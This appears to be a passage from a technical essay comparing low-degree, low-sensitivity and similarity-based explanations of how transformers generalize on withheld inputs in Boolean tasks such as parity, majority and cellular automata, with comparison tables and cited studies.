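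A further experiment could separate the two explanations by keeping every bit relevant while making both searching and counting useless. The target would be 1 only for one fixed string containing both 0s and 1s. Each negative training example would swap a 0 and a 1 among the first 15 bits, and each test example would swap a 0 and a 1 among the last five, so the number of 0s would never change. The lowest-degree fit would still be linear and ignore the last five bits. If the transformer missed the swaps in those five bits, the absence of irrelevant bits couldn't by itself explain its success on the conjunction.

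### Parity in a cellular automaton

Gray's cellular automaton experiment tested a different explanation, that transformers can only predict new cases from their similarity to training examples. In a parity rule, flipping any bit reverses the output, so the nearest neighbors of a withheld pattern all have the wrong answer. Gray proves that nearest-neighbor voting, random forests and several kernel methods therefore get the withheld entry wrong, whereas a transformer sometimes recovers it.

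The lowest-degree fit also has the wrong sign on this pattern, so a wrong answer doesn't distinguish it from prediction by similarity. The two are in fact closely related. Consider kernel regression in which the similarity of two patterns falls by a factor r, between 0 and 1, for each bit that differs. Working out the expression in Gray's proof without its noise term gives an output on the withheld k-bit pattern of

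1 − (1 + r)^k

times the correct answer. As r approaches 0, the output approaches 0, as in the fit with the smallest total weight. As r approaches 1, it approaches −3 for two bits and −7 for three, which are the values of the minimum-degree interpolator. Minimum-degree interpolation is therefore the limit of a similarity method in which similarity falls off very slowly with distance. The rough leakage formula for random features corresponds to r = (d − 1)/(d + 1), so more input bits mean a slower fall.

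This prediction doesn't apply to Gray's transformer because the loss covers four successive steps of the automaton. Suppose 111 is the withheld pattern and the row is 0011100. The correct next row is 0101010. If the network wrongly turns the middle cell into 0, the row becomes 0100010, and the network's predictions for the three middle cells at the following step are all wrong. In the correct row, those cells have the patterns 101, 010 and 101, which aren't withheld, so the loss counts all three errors. In the two-bit parity task, the network gives one answer per string, and no later prediction depends on it.

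The same rule applies to every cell, which also helps. On average, about 12.5 of the 101 cells in a row have the withheld pattern. If the network uses one rule throughout, the errors that follow from these cells all help correct a single entry. Sharing the rule wouldn't be enough on its own, though, because Gray hides the pattern wherever it occurs.

The training curves suggest that the network starts with the wrong rule. Accuracy on the hidden pattern stays near 0%, not 50%, until accuracy on the visible patterns passes about 85%, then rises sharply. In two networks that reached 100%, Gray fitted a polynomial to the outputs and found large coefficients on the products of two and three cells, so these networks had learned the high-degree terms.

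Degree doesn't explain why some patterns were harder to recover than others, because the calculation is the same for all eight by symmetry. Of the six patterns that Gray trained for 220 epochs, the transformer recovered four in all ten runs and the other two in only three and four runs. Those two are numbered 0 and 7, which presumably means 000 and 111.

The experiment also lacks the most useful control for our purposes, a network trained on single steps of the parity rule. Gray tested single-step training on a more complicated rule with eight hidden patterns, and accuracy was 63.1%. Always giving the most common answer for those patterns would score about the same (62.5%).

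In another task, Gray trained transformers on chains of two operations, such as XOR followed by OR, on integers from 0 to 63. Each network was trained on 48 of the 49 possible pairs of operations and tested on the remaining one. The transformers averaged 41.8% accuracy over all choices of the missing pair, compared with 4.3% for kernel regression and 0% for a multilayer perceptron. For XOR followed by OR, writing out the intermediate results raised accuracy from 29.1% to 73.2%. Each written step uses one operation, and every operation appears in training, so a simple fit to the individual steps can still be right for a new pair.

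### Low sensitivity as a rival to low degree

The sensitivity of a function at an input is the number of bits for which flipping that bit alone changes the output. The average sensitivity is the mean of this number over all inputs. Parity of n bits has the highest possible average sensitivity, n.

Average sensitivity is also the sum of the influences of all the bits. Adding them up counts each term's squared coefficient once for every bit in the term:

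average sensitivity = Σ |T| × (coefficient of T)².

Here T is a set of bits and |T| is its size. For a function with outputs ±1, the squared coefficients add up to 1, so average sensitivity is a weighted average of the terms' degrees, while the degree is their maximum. The two can differ a lot. For example, the majority of 15 bits has degree 15 but average sensitivity 3.14, about the same as the parity of three bits.

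For networks with real-number outputs, we can use the sum itself as the definition. To compute it, we flip each bit of an input in turn, add up the squared changes in output, average this total over all inputs, and divide by four. When an interpolator minimizes this sum, its output on each withheld input is the average of its outputs on the inputs one bit flip away.

In two-bit parity without (−1, −1), both neighbors that differ in a relevant bit have the answer −1, so the lowest-sensitivity fit also gives −1. It is the function

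(x0 + x1 + x0x1 − 1)/2.

The least sensitive interpolator, (x0 + x1 + x0x1 − 1)/2, has degree 2 and an average sensitivity of 1. The minimum-degree interpolator, x0 + x1 − 1, has degree 1 and an average sensitivity of 2, so the two measures rank these interpolators in opposite orders. For the withheld pattern, the first interpolator predicts −1 and the second predicts −3. The sensitivity hypothesis therefore predicts a leakage of 1/2, and the degree hypothesis predicts 0.

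The table gives the corresponding errors for the four main tasks, averaged over all inputs. The last column shows the errors Ma and colleagues measured for their unmodified transformer. Their figure for the weighted pairs covered only the withheld half, so the table shows half that value.

| Target | Lowest degree | Lowest average sensitivity | Smallest total weight | Ma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
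| Two-bit parity | 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 1.41 |
| Majority of three | 1 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Cyclic sum | 8 | 1.60 | 1.88 | 4.00 |
| Three weighted pairs | 9.63 | 4.28 | 2.41 | 7.49 |

In every row, the measured error lies between the lowest-degree and lowest-sensitivity predictions. It is very close to the sensitivity prediction for majority and closer to the degree prediction for the weighted pairs. The transformer that Abbe and colleagues trained had an error of 8.14 on the cyclic sum, which supports the degree prediction much more clearly.

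Tests with frozen bits also favor degree over sensitivity. If the target is x0x1 and x0 is frozen, the lowest-sensitivity fit has a leakage of 1/3, but the encoder's leakage was negligible. For the parity of four bits with one frozen, the leakage predicted from sensitivity is 3/7, which is too high when the string contains several irrelevant bits and too low when it contains none. Neither degree nor sensitivity explains why the transformer almost recovered the true parity when there were no irrelevant bits.

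Sensitivity does better on the conjunction. Of the 16 training strings, 15 have the answer 0, so averaging over neighbors makes the output close to 0 almost everywhere else. On a string with a single 0 among the last five bits, I estimate the output would be roughly 0.07, which counts as correct.

It also does better on Pushkin and colleagues' integer task, in which the transformer learned to output the smaller of two numbers instead of their product. We can treat two inputs as neighbors if they differ in one position.

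| Withheld pair | Lowest degree | Lowest sensitivity | What the transformer learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 and −1 | −3 | −0.75 | −1 |
| −1 and 0 | −2 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 0 and 0 | −1 | −0.25 | 0 |

The sensitivity prediction is much closer, though not exact. It also makes precise Pushkin and colleagues' suggestion that nearby training examples influence the answer.

### Evidence that transformers prefer low sensitivity

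Most of the evidence for a sensitivity bias doesn't involve withheld patterns. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues, 2022) first compared transformers with LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads its input one symbol at a time, using random weights and no training. When the weights came from a wide range, transformers were much more likely than LSTMs to compute functions of low sensitivity. With the smaller starting weights used in practice, both had low sensitivity, but that of transformers was still somewhat lower.

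They then trained both kinds of network on 1,000 random 40-bit strings with random labels. There was no rule to learn, so a network's behavior on other strings reflected only its own biases. Both kinds fitted the labels and became more sensitive during training, but transformers ended with much lower sensitivity. This supports a general preference for smooth functions. It doesn't show whether sensitivity or degree is the better measure, because functions with little weight on high-degree terms tend to be low on both.

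In *Trapped by simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) changed the preference for simple functions directly. They flipped some input bits at random after computing the correct labels, and tested whether a network trained on these noisy inputs would learn the original function. Noise that flips each bit with probability p multiplies the coefficient of an m-bit product by (1 − 2p)^m, so it weakens high-degree terms the most. For most functions, the best predictor on noisy inputs is therefore simpler than the original function.

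Peters and colleagues chose a target and a simpler "trap" function that were almost equally accurate on noisy data, to separate the network's bias from the effect of the noise. Transformers learned the trap. With an added loss term that rewarded high sensitivity, they could learn the target instead, but only when the term's strength was within a narrow range. Even with this term, they didn't learn a target that was much less accurate than the simpler function.

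Such a reward changes the preference for simplicity without supplying any withheld answers, so it is also a promising way to test minimum-degree bias. Two-bit parity without (−1, −1) would be a poor task for this test because the true parity and the minimum-degree interpolator both have a sensitivity of 2. Four-bit parity with a frozen bit would be better because the true function has a sensitivity of 4, while the minimum-degree interpolator has a sensitivity of 3.

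### Why sensitive functions are hard to learn

Hahn and Rofin (2024) prove in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* that, on long inputs, a transformer can fit a sensitive function only at a sharp minimum, where small changes to the weights greatly increase the loss. According to *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025), Vasudeva and colleagues found a similar association outside Boolean functions, where lower sensitivity went with flatter minima and better robustness.

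Lintilhac makes a related argument about degree. A transformer can compute parity by adding the bits and then applying a function that alternates between two values. Higher-degree targets need a function that oscillates more, which requires larger weights and makes the loss more sharply curved. Flatness could therefore produce a preference for low degree or for low sensitivity, so we can't tell from evidence that training favors flat minima whether degree or sensitivity will predict the errors better.

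Average sensitivity also misses some of what makes a function hard. Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, instead count the inputs with each sensitivity value. They prove that, for long enough inputs, a transformer with random weights almost surely has many inputs on which flipping any single bit leaves the answer unchanged. Parity has no such inputs. The function that returns the first bit has none either, although its degree and average sensitivity are both 1. Majority has exponentially many, despite its high degree.

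This result has little bearing on the short strings in the experiments above. For a two-layer transformer with 64-dimensional vectors, the guaranteed number of zero-sensitivity inputs is N^10.75, where N is the input length. That is more than the number of N-bit strings until N reaches 65, so the guarantee can't apply at 15, 20 or 40 bits. In Kövér and colleagues' experiments, transformers reliably learned both majority and the first-bit function at moderate lengths.

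A separate 2024 paper by Abbe and colleagues introduces globality, which is roughly the smallest number of input positions one must look at, besides knowing how often each symbol occurs, to predict the answer better than by guessing. They propose that transformers can't efficiently learn tasks with high globality from scratch. This claim is about whether training succeeds. Globality depends only on the training distribution and its labels, so it is the same whichever function the network learns to fit the training data, and it can't be used to predict the network's answers on the withheld inputs.
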